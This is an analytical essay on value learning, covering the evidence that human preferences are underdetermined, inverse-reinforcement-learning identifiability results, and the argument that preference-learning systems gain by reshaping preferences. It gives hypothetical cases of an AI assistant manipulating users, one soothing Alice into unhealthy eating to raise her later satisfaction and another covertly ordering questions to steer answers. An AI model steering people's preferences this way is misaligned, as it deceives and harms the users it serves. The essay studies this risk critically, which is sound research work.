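# Underdetermined human preferences and the influence of AI systems that learn them

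## The argument in outline

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Designers have a system infer people's wants from evidence and pursue them, rather than specifying its aims in advance. This assumes that there is something definite to infer. One line of criticism is that many human preferences are too inconsistent, context-dependent and unsettled for a system simply to find. On this view, a system that learns these preferences must also settle them, and so shapes the people it is learning from. In the most pessimistic version, AI systems will routinely manipulate people unless someone can supply a principled rule for which changes in a person's values are acceptable.

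### A survey about reporters

In his November 2017 blog post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the problem with an old opinion survey. When interviewers first asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When the interviewers reversed the order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), a paper on modelling human judgement with the mathematics of quantum theory, gives the same two figures for the communist journalists, 36% and 73%, and attributes them to a 1950 study.

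The survey researchers Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment decades later and found a similar result, which Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) describe in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. Roughly half of the respondents accepted communist reporters when that question came first, and nearly three quarters did when it came second. Schuman and Presser think that people who have just demanded access for American reporters feel bound to be even-handed. People asked about communist reporters first don't have that thought in mind, so they answer from their attitude to communism or the Soviet Union.

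Nobody in the 1950 study heard both orders, so we can't tell from its figures whose answers depended on the order. But if the two groups of respondents were alike, the 37-point gap means that at least 37 in every 100 would have answered differently about communist reporters if the interviewer had swapped the questions. Armstrong supposes that this was true of most people, which is possible, but the figures aren't enough to show it.

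Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, reanalysed the later experiment, dividing respondents by their answer about the Russian reporters. Nearly all of those who would let the Russians in also wanted Russia to let the Americans in, 96% in one order and 99% in the other. Among those who would keep the Russians out, 40% supported access for Americans when the American question came first, but only 22% when it came second. (The column headings in Smith's table are the other way round, but his text and the group sizes both fit this reading.) The order therefore mainly affected the answers of people who would keep the Russians out. In other pairs of questions, Smith found large shifts among people in the middle of a scale. He suggests that many of them had no fixed attitude, an explanation he calls plausible but unproven.

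On Armstrong's account, the swayable respondents held both a soft attachment to press freedom and a soft nationalism. The first question triggered one more strongly than the other, and there was no further fact about which was their true view. But the survey is also compatible with a less radical reading. In Tourangeau and Rasinski's model, a respondent interprets the question, retrieves some relevant beliefs, forms a judgement from them and then picks an answer. People tend to retrieve whatever comes to mind most easily, so a stable attitude can produce unstable answers. If that is what happened, the survey measured stable attitudes poorly, and a better survey could have measured them well.

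A survey alone seems unable to decide between these readings. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, note that researchers can in principle check an answer about hourly pay against another source, whereas an opinion has no outside true value to check it against. An experiment can therefore show that two question orders produce different answers without showing which order is better. The lack of a check does not prove that there is no fact of the matter. Kalton and Schuman also report that many experiments on question order found no effect, even with closely related questions, so the example of the reporters is striking but probably not typical.

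### Preferences, reward functions and value learners

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome or action above another. For example, someone may prefer admitting the reporters to excluding them. Values are more general and lasting preferences, such as a commitment to a free press.

To act on preferences, an AI system needs them in a form it can calculate with. This is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of events a number, higher for what the person prefers. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the system is in state s_t at time t, takes an action a_t and arrives in a new state s_{t+1}. The reward function R gives that transition a number, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of these numbers over time. It can therefore compare plans that no person has ever compared.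 But R must give the same transition the same number every time, which is a strict requirement for a person's preferences to meet. No such rule fits someone who would admit the reporters after one question and exclude them after another, unless the order of the questions counts as part of the transition.

A value learner is a system that infers a reward function from evidence about people and acts to maximise it. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version, in which the system learns from human behaviour an explicit function that captures what humans care about, then pursues it more capably than humans could. A system that copied people would at best match them. The function is learned because hand-written ones tend to go wrong, since even small errors can lead to bad results. To isolate the question of what the system should aim at, the post assumes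 unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and observe what they do. Armstrong's worry still applies under these assumptions. If a person's answer depends on what they encountered first, unlimited data will show their answers for every order of encounters, but the system will still need a way to choose among them.

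Developers train current chatbots partly on a more modest version of the same idea. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. The finished chatbot need not contain an explicit reward function, so the training process as a whole resembles a value learner more than the chatbot does. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) learn from behaviour, generally counting a click or other sign of engagement as the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques of both kinds treat a person's preferences as a single, static reward function, although people's preferences change, sometimes because of the system itself.

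### The five steps

The full argument combines work by people who began with different problems. The earliest work was in psychology, where, as Tourangeau and Rasinski note, a 1980 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that people often lack well-formed opinions, and that their stated preferences then vary with subtle differences in how someone poses the problem. Research on "constructed preferences" grew from this observation. Armstrong, coming from AI safety, writes that he saw an agent could manipulate the values it was meant to maximise, and began looking for ways to prevent this. His papers on the subject study "riggable" learning, in which an agent's actions can shift, on average, what it ends up learning. At Berkeley, Carroll and colleagues started from preferences that change over time, and asked which of them a system should serve. The combined argument is as follows.

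1. Many human preferences are underdetermined: no fact about the person selects one answer.
2. A value learner needs a definite reward function, so it must resolve these preferences, which means choosing one definite reading where several are possible.
3. Resolving the preferences and acting on the result influences the person, including what the person goes on to prefer.
4. A system that maximises the resolved preferences gains by steering them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.
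5. Designers should therefore expect manipulation, unless a principled rule says which changes in a person's preferences are acceptable.

The survey bears on the opening premise only indirectly. It shows that preferences depend on context, but context-dependent, inconsistent and underdetermined preferences are different things. Armstrong also gives the example of a politician, who can change the opinions of much of the public with one pronouncement, and notes that people will have to take positions on political questions that do not exist yet, which their present values presumably do little to settle. In a discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, one suggestion was that even a person's considered life goals depend on which convincing moral argument they happen to hear. A commenter accepted this but hoped that, without outside pressure, the order of arguments would rarely overturn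 what they now considered most important. The premise is only about many preferences, not all, so it allows for stable cores of this kind, though they would limit how much is left for a machine to settle.

A value learner must resolve what is unsettled in human preferences almost by definition, since it maximises one function and has to get that function from somewhere. No procedure for doing this is neutral. Armstrong asks whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values, and answers by asking whether you want it to. Deciding how much weight the drunken self deserves is a value judgement, which people probably make while sober. A commenter on the post proposed leaving the incoherence alone and building AI systems that present the world to people in ways they would approve of. The reply was that choosing how to do this is equivalent to choosing among the values.

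A system that inferred someone's preferences from old records and then did nothing would not influence that person, but a system that asks questions or acts on what it infers can. Tourangeau and Rasinski note that the context of a question sometimes changes attitudes lastingly, for instance when it leads someone to apply a norm they had not seen as relevant. Armstrong adds that a view someone holds almost by accident can become part of their identity once others attack it. In the same way, an answer that someone gave because of how a system asked the question could become a conviction.

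Armstrong's post shows, at most, that if contingent facts fix our future values, a powerful enough agent can manipulate those values by manipulating the facts. Whether the agent gains from doing so depends on its objective. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its designers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it has learned that soothing her worries about health raises satisfaction more than constant encouragement does. It therefore soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. The assistant gains because its reward depends on the satisfaction of the later Alice, whose preferences it helped to shape. If the reward depended on her original preferences instead, this particular incentive would disappear, though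 Carroll and colleagues argue that such an objective can give the system an incentive to keep people as they were.

The assistant would gain by changing Alice's preferences even if they were perfectly definite on every day of her life. The first two steps are therefore not strictly necessary for the worry about incentives, which remains even for someone who rejects them, perhaps because they read the press survey as a fault of measurement. Underdetermination adds a difficulty for the obvious remedy, which is to try to tie the reward to Alice's true preference rather than to her changing moods. If she has no true preference, designers need some other standard. One candidate is her meta-preferences, meaning her own preferences about how her preferences should change.

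### Influence, incentive and manipulation

The five steps move from influence, to an incentive, to manipulation, and one of these can be unavoidable without the others being so. Suppose an assistant has to learn what its user thinks about foreign reporters. It has to put one of the two questions first, and the order may affect the answers. Compared with never asking, the assistant has influenced the user, but if it tosses a coin for the order, it does so without steering. Now suppose its reward depends on how well policy ends up matching the user's stated view, and that a ban on communist reporters is the easier policy to deliver. The assistant then has an incentive to ask about the communist reporters first. Few people would call it manipulation if the assistant explained what it was doing and set out the case for even-handedness, but most would if it kept quiet about the order because the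 trick worked better that way.

It seems right that any system that does something useful unavoidably influences people's preferences, at least compared with a system that does nothing. This is not very alarming, since teachers and friends influence people's preferences too.

The claim that an incentive to influence is unavoidable is much stronger, because it covers all objectives. An objective creates such an incentive when every policy that is optimal under it changes the person's preferences relative to the baseline. One badly chosen objective, like that of Alice's assistant, cannot show that all objectives have this property. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings only inaction counts as optimal. This is serious evidence, but eight examples do not prove impossibility, and they conclude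 only that a straightforward solution may not exist. A system that does nothing is a weak counterexample, since it avoids the incentive by being useless.

To show that manipulation is unavoidable, one would also have to show that the system is capable of the influence it is rewarded for and that this influence is objectionable, on most accounts because it is covert or bypasses the person's judgement. The mathematics of incentives does not establish this. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story around an example, while keeping its formal structure fixed, can make influence that looked sinister look desirable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in ways they find acceptable, without a settled theory of which of a person's preferences count when that person changes.

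## Inconsistent, context-dependent and underdetermined preferences

The argument assumes that, on many questions, no fact about a person determines a single answer. The survey about foreign reporters could not establish this, because fixed attitudes that the interviewers measured badly could have produced the same figures. Other experiments are more informative because researchers questioned the same person twice or removed the obvious sources of error. These experiments show different things about different kinds of unsettled preference.

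### Kinds of unsettled preference

*Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018) describes human values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. Values are contradictory when a person has firm opinions that conflict, such as a love of food and a wish to be thin. They are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and may answer very differently depending on how a question is phrased. New technologies often put people in this position because their existing values don't cover the new cases. Values are changeable because they shift, often predictably, with social pressure, new roles in life or new information, and Armstrong suspects that people don't notice most of these shifts. They are manipulable because a capable person, and potentially an advanced AI system, can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push a person's values in a particular direction.

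Armstrong sees no clear line between underdefined and contradictory values. The same two values can conflict in both cases, with the only difference being how firmly they are held. For example, the swayable survey respondents were mildly attached to both press freedom and their country. If both attachments grew strong, the order of the questions would no longer matter much, but the respondents would have two commitments they could not both meet.

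This definition of "underdefined" is weaker than the argument needs. A person can hold an opinion weakly, and waver when the wording changes, but still have a faint, real preference for one side. A preference is underdetermined only if nothing else about the person, including what they would think after reflection, settles which answer is theirs. Evidence of wavering therefore supports the premise only if there is some reason to think the person has no real preference.

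Several other conditions can look like unsettled preferences from outside. One is ignorance of consequences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of households choosing between energy suppliers that sell an identical product at different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, many people fail to choose the cheapest. They want to pay less but have got the sums wrong, so their choices give little reason to think that their preferences about price are unsettled.

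A preference can also be incomplete, meaning that the person neither ranks one option above the other nor regards them as equally good. If cake and fruit were exactly tied for someone, taking ten cents off the price of the cake would make them prefer it, whereas someone with an incomplete preference may still be unable to rank the two. An incomplete preference is a definite fact about the person, since "neither" is the correct answer when asked which they prefer. When a preference is underdetermined, the person leans towards cake in one setting and fruit in another, and no fact settles whether they really prefer cake, fruit or neither. The difference hardly matters for a value learner, since its reward function has to place the two options in one order either way.

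Context-dependence, by contrast, is only a pattern in behaviour in which a person's choice changes with the setting while the options stay the same. Any of these conditions can produce it, but it can also occur without them. Infante and colleagues draw on the economist Michael Bacharach, who pointed out that whether two options count as the same depends on how the theorist divides up the world. If a theorist treats "the cake at the front of the counter" and "the cake at the back" as different options, a customer who wants only the one at the front is consistent.

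### Framing, pricing and anchoring

The best-known demonstration of context-dependence is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked university students to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A separate group of 155 read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

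Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost matters a little less. If v is the value a person attaches to an outcome, saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, or v(200) > ⅓v(600), which favours the certain option. But losing 400 is more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, or v(−400) < ⅔v(−600), which favours the gamble. (Their full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) The wording sets the reference point and so determines which inequality applies.

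Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among students, and the Many Labs project later replicated it across dozens of samples, though the effect was smaller. But the problem is designed so that both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who cared only about the expected number of survivors would be indifferent between them, and could choose according to the wording without contradicting themselves.

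In another problem from the same paper, students made two choices side by side. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. While 73% chose this pair, only 3% chose the opposite pair. Yet the opposite pair offers a larger gain and a smaller loss at the same odds. Combined, the popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

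The gambling problem shows that people sometimes have a settled preference even when most of them choose against it. They preferred more money to less, and a clearer presentation brought this out. No such presentation is available for the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people want their preferences not to depend on wording, but that in a case like this it isn't obvious which of the two preferences they should give up. As with the survey answers, there is no outside standard to check them against, so the disease problem leaves open whether people have a settled preference at all.

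Both of these experiments compared separate groups of people. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had the same 261 male undergraduates choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair had the higher chance of winning, and the other offered the larger prize. In one pair, which Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) reproduce, the safer bet gave a 97% chance of winning $4 and a 3% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 31% chance of winning $16 and a 69% chance of losing $1.50. Their average winnings are nearly equal, at about $3.85 and $3.93. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

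An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how stable the pattern can be. A student had chosen the safer of two bets three times. He had also priced each bet three times, valuing the safer one at 400 points every time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. He told Lichtenstein, who interviewed him, that he was satisfied with his bids and choices. A slip of attention would not normally produce such a consistent pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic found such reversals again in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*), and Tversky and Kahneman cite further work, including an experiment by the economists Grether and Plott, in which real payoffs did not remove them.

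Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so a large prize raises the price they give. This would explain why prices favour long shots, but it does not show that choices come from a deeper ranking. Choosing is also a procedure, and it may be biased towards the likelier win. Someone who believes in hidden preferences may still be right that pricing is biased and that choice is the better measure.

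### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tried to rule out the explanation that people gave such answers because the questions were unfamiliar and concerned things they had never experienced. They first showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases. Students with numbers in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, against $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

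In a second experiment, 132 people, mostly students, listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched tone. Some then said whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, others whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group got no such question. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the tone for various lengths of time, with real money at stake. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group for about 40. The tone has no market price to remember, and everyone had already heard it, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the gap.

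Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine, and that nothing in the person determines a price within that range. The first answer is accidental, but it then guides later ones. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle will want to pay more for a better one. Because the later answers are consistent with the first, they all look as if they came from stable preferences, even though the starting point was arbitrary.

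Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that there is no fact to find, though only about the narrow matter of what a good is worth to someone in dollars. A class of 55 is a small sample for estimating the size of the effect, and economists who have since run similar experiments have often found weaker effects. The students also seem to have known which keyboard or wine they preferred, even if they didn't know what it was worth to them in dollars. An AI system that only had to choose between two bottles for them could rely on their ranking, but one that had to weigh wine against other uses of their money would need that dollar value.

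Asking people to explain their answers is of limited help. In experiments on what they call choice blindness, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall secretly swapped the option people had chosen for one they had rejected. Many people did not notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. This makes a person's explanation of a choice weaker evidence that they had a preference, although the people in the experiments may still have preferred their original option.

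### Moral judgments over two weeks

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how steady people's moral preferences are by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The results come from 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

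When shown the same case repeatedly, people departed from their own most common answer about 6–20% of the time on average. The upper figure is substantial, because each case appeared so few times that even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their most common answer only about 35% of the time. Answers were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

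Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it correlates with the difficulty of the case, the number of features a person considers and, more weakly, longer deliberation. The correlation with difficulty does not quite support this conclusion, because random noise around a settled preference would also cause the most instability in hard cases. If a person has a fixed ranking but makes small random errors in applying it, the errors will seldom change the answer when the two patients are far apart in the ranking, but often will when they are close.

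Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change by fitting a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people relied on fewer features as time went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system would have reason to follow the later answers only if the second explanation were right, but records of choices cannot show which one is. The researchers regard this as a basic limit on learning preferences from choices alone. Models also predicted the choices of the least stable people less accurately, with error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable.

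The study covered days rather than years, and its participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence of how doctors would judge real ones. But it does show that preferences can be unstable even on serious moral questions.

### Whether settled preferences lie beneath the error

The main objection to the premise is that people in these experiments really have preferences and are guessing at what they are. A commenter on Armstrong's definitions argued that if he could live for a while in the world where he chose A, then in the one where he chose B, his preference between them would become far more certain and harder to manipulate. On this view, people waver because they are bad at foreseeing and evaluating consequences, and a system with better foresight could tell them what they had wanted all along.

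The LessWrong post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives another argument for the objection. People say things like "I thought I wanted this, but then I tried it", as they would about a mistaken belief. The post proposes that people have beliefs about their own values, and that feelings of pleasure or disgust are evidence about those values. In its example, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. They feel disgusted on learning that escamoles are ant larvae, but later decide that the disgust is an automatic reaction to insects and therefore poor evidence about what they value. They discount it, much as a scientist would discount a reading from a faulty thermometer. If people learn what they value in this way, we should expect inconsistent answers from someone who is still learning, and those answers give no reason to think that there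 is nothing to discover.

Many economists have similarly treated context-dependent choices as mistakes, and tried to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this "preference purification". The approach works well for the energy tariffs, and it would have worked for the pair of gambles that all 86 people got right once they could see the totals.

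Infante and colleagues argue that correcting people's errors to find their true preferences fails in harder cases because it assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner with complete and consistent preferences who is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for framing to matter so much, but that does not tell us whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. The economists who speak of correcting the error have not explained what kind of reasoning would produce the right figure.

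Their central example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently on a cafeteria counter. They imagine a second person, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but he still has to weigh pleasure against health, and there may be no correct formula for that. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he will feel the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent dish, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by giving in to it. So perfect reasoning may not remove the context-dependence.

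Even if a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one wherever his reasons didn't settle the order, and a ranking invented by an imaginary person is hardly one that Joe had all along.

Defenders of purification have replied that they need no such inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification can rest on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This avoids the implausible psychology, but it doesn't obviously help identify the purified preferences, because more than one set of attitudes can fit together. Tversky and Kahneman had already complained that the demand for coherence requires people to resolve their inconsistencies but gives no guidance on how. Someone troubled by the disease problem could become consistent by always preferring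 certainty or by always preferring the gamble.

In the SuperReasoner example, Infante and colleagues suppose that the relative value of cake and fruit is undetermined and show that this leads to no contradiction. That is enough to refute the assumption that a hidden ranking must always exist, but it gives no indication of how often one is missing. The commenter who wanted to live through both outcomes may well be right about much everyday hesitation, including most choices of career or city, where people know very little about what they are choosing.

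Talk of discovering one's values is also weaker evidence than it first appears. A footnote in the LessWrong post concedes that a confused reasoner can hold beliefs about things that do not exist, such as the location of a dog that nobody owns. People might similarly hold beliefs about their true preference between two options, and revise them in good faith, when they have no such preference. The feelings that serve as evidence may also depend on the order of events. Someone who hears about the larvae before the first bite may never enjoy the taste, whereas another person enjoys it before finding out. The post allows people to discount misleading reactions, but they still have to decide which ones are misleading, and two people with the same initial dispositions could decide differently after different first meals.

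Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people with inconsistent preferences ask "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" An accurate forecast of satisfaction could settle many of these inconsistencies, but this approach assumes that satisfaction is what the person wants. They add that the framing of a decision sometimes changes how its results feel. For example, a person who thinks of a financial loss as a small change in total wealth may suffer less from it than one who thinks of it as a loss. In such cases, the forecast also depends on the framing.

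### Where preferences are firm

People in all of the experiments had some settled preferences. Nobody preferred less money to more once the comparison was plain, and nearly all the business students agreed on which keyboard or wine was better. Armstrong, whose post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* introduced the survey of reporters, accepts that some respondents presumably held press freedom or national security as a firm value. He thinks people are most changeable on the issues they have thought about least. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review a wide range of psychological research in *Constructive Alignment* and report that abstract values such as security and benevolence are relatively persistent, while choosing mostly alters preferences that were weak or uncertain beforehand.

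As Kanwal and Tran note, firm general values like these guide people's choices without uniquely determining them. Two participants in the kidney study could consistently agree that it is good to save years of life and to protect children who depend on a parent. Those values don't determine how many extra years of life should count as much as having one dependent child. The premise is most plausible for exchange rates like this and for questions that are new to the person, and a system acting on someone's behalf would constantly face both. It is least plausible where one option is better in nearly every respect.

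Firmness also doesn't prove that a preference existed before anyone asked about it. The people who priced the unpleasant tone gave orderly answers, asking for more money when it lasted longer, but the general level of their prices came from a figure on a screen. An observer who saw only their answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

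## Why evidence about a person does not fix one set of preferences

The second step of the argument is that a value learner must resolve unsettled preferences, because it needs one reward function to maximise. Someone's answers may waver from one survey to the next, but even a complete record of what they would do in every situation would not identify a single account of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the learner must also make assumptions that no observation can check.

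### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

The usual technique for inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. Most versions assume that people choose the best action, or at least that their errors are random. But people also make systematic errors, so the learner has to infer both what the person wants and how they go about getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second unknown a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. If the person follows policy π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with the evidence when p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing.

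At least four explanations fit the behavior of Joe, the cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent. If his reward function R gives 1 for taking the prominent dish and 0 for taking the other, a fully rational Joe takes the prominent dish. If R instead gives −1 for the prominent dish and 0 for the other, a fully anti-rational Joe, who always picks the option he values least, also takes the prominent dish. He does the same if he wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. A friend would probably offer a fourth explanation, that Joe wants fruit but is easily distracted.

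| How Joe plans | What Joe wants | What a system serving that want would give him |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | The prominent dish (R) | The prominent dish |
| Fully anti-rational | The other dish (−R) | The other dish |
| Follows a fixed rule | Nothing (0 for everything) | Either |
| Rational, but distracted by whatever is prominent | Fruit | Fruit |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour from Joe, but an AI system would feed him differently depending on which one it accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the first three for any policy. They also prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is that a planner that follows the fixed rule ignores the reward function, so we can pair it with any reward function, including one on which Joe wants to starve.

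Two other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves a person's ranking unchanged, so it doesn't matter that a learner can't tell the two versions apart. Ambiguity that comes from observing someone in too few environments can be reduced by observing them in more, although this would not help a learner distinguish between Joe's possible planners.

The potential loss from getting this wrong is large. A policy's regret is the expected reward of the best policy minus its own. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy a system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Under the reward function with the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies, a policy that falls x short of the best is D − x above the worst. Reversing every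 reward makes the worst policy the best, so the same policy now falls D − x short. Either x or D − x must be at least D/2, so the policy's regret is at least D/2 under one of the two reward functions. This is a worst case, since it treats every reward function as a live possibility. Most people would dismiss the starving Joe at once, but it is hard to say what entitles a learner to do the same.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

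Scientists usually dismiss silly explanations by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from general relativity. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but a physicist who believed in the angels would make all the same predictions. Preferences are different because an AI system that maximises the wrong one of two equally predictive reward functions may do great harm.

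Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Given any compatible pair, a short extra instruction ("apply p to R") recovers the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Given π, a short extra instruction also builds each of the three odd pairs in the table: the rational Joe, the anti-rational Joe and the Joe who follows a rule. Putting these together, for each odd pair and every compatible pair (p, R),

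K(odd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. The odd explanations are therefore among the simplest available. Moreover, reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols. Simplicity therefore cannot separate a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, but they would already need to know which pair is sensible.

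Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones. To describe the students whose social security numbers affected their bids, for example, it would have to specify how far each number moved each student's price, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake in cases where people disagree. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of decision theory. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about it, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

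This is suggestive but not a proof, and someone may yet find a simple theory of human error. The main result would still hold, because if the sensible pair were as simple as the odd ones, simplicity could not decide between them. The conjecture matters only for the stronger claim that a learner looking for the simplest explanation would favour a wrong one.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. If running time counts as well as program length, the Joe who follows a rule is still among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a Joe who follows a fixed rule on weekdays and rationally wants the prominent dish at weekends.

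### A limit on evidence and the absence of a fact

Seeing how a person reasons, as well as how she behaves, would sometimes settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house who calls rather than folds against a very confident opponent. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read her reasoning as a program, and it estimated her chances from the cards alone, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But this assumes that we know which part of the program represents her chances of winning, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

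In other cases, there may be nothing further to find. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program we know. It presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the next flip, when it returns to the first. We could say that it wants to press the first button and that flipping the switch is something like coercive brain surgery. We could equally say that it wants to press the second and that the flip frees it from an unwanted obligation, or that the switch changes its desires. A commenter objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently after a click, but we don't attribute desires to pens. The objection seems right about this agent, but it implies that a reward function is the wrong description, and a value learner has to produce one anyway. The reply was that many human values, the ones we haven't analysed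 much, respond to random considerations in much the same way.

The poker player's preference is unidentifiable from her call because she wants one thing, but the call doesn't show which. The preference of the agent with the buttons is underdetermined because we know everything about the agent, and that still doesn't determine what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only unidentifiable preferences, since a person could have exactly one true reward function and their behaviour would still fit all the others. The theorem therefore can't support the first step of the argument, which has to rest on the psychological evidence. But it supports the second step even for someone who rejects the first, because a learner needs something besides the evidence in either case.

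Armstrong draws a related contrast between two questions in *Learning values, or defining them?*. The first is whether a teapot is currently orbiting between Earth and Mars. Nobody can check, but we assume there is an answer. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona scored with his hand. We know everything relevant about the match, but whether Argentina won properly depends on what we mean by winning.

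Researchers tend to write as though there were a true reward function R for human values and a procedure P for estimating it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases P is really a definition of human values. When P gives an odd result, someone who believes in R will try to make P converge on it better, whereas someone who regards P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. He thinks treating P as a definition is safer even if moral realists are right and R exists, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of R, and it is hard to improve convergence on something undefined.

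This is good advice about exchange rates between values, where there may well be no R. It fits less well with the households that chose expensive energy tariffs because they miscalculated, since it seems a procedure could discover that they wanted to pay less. But their choices are also compatible with a wish to pay more, and we reject that explanation because of what we already believe about people and money.

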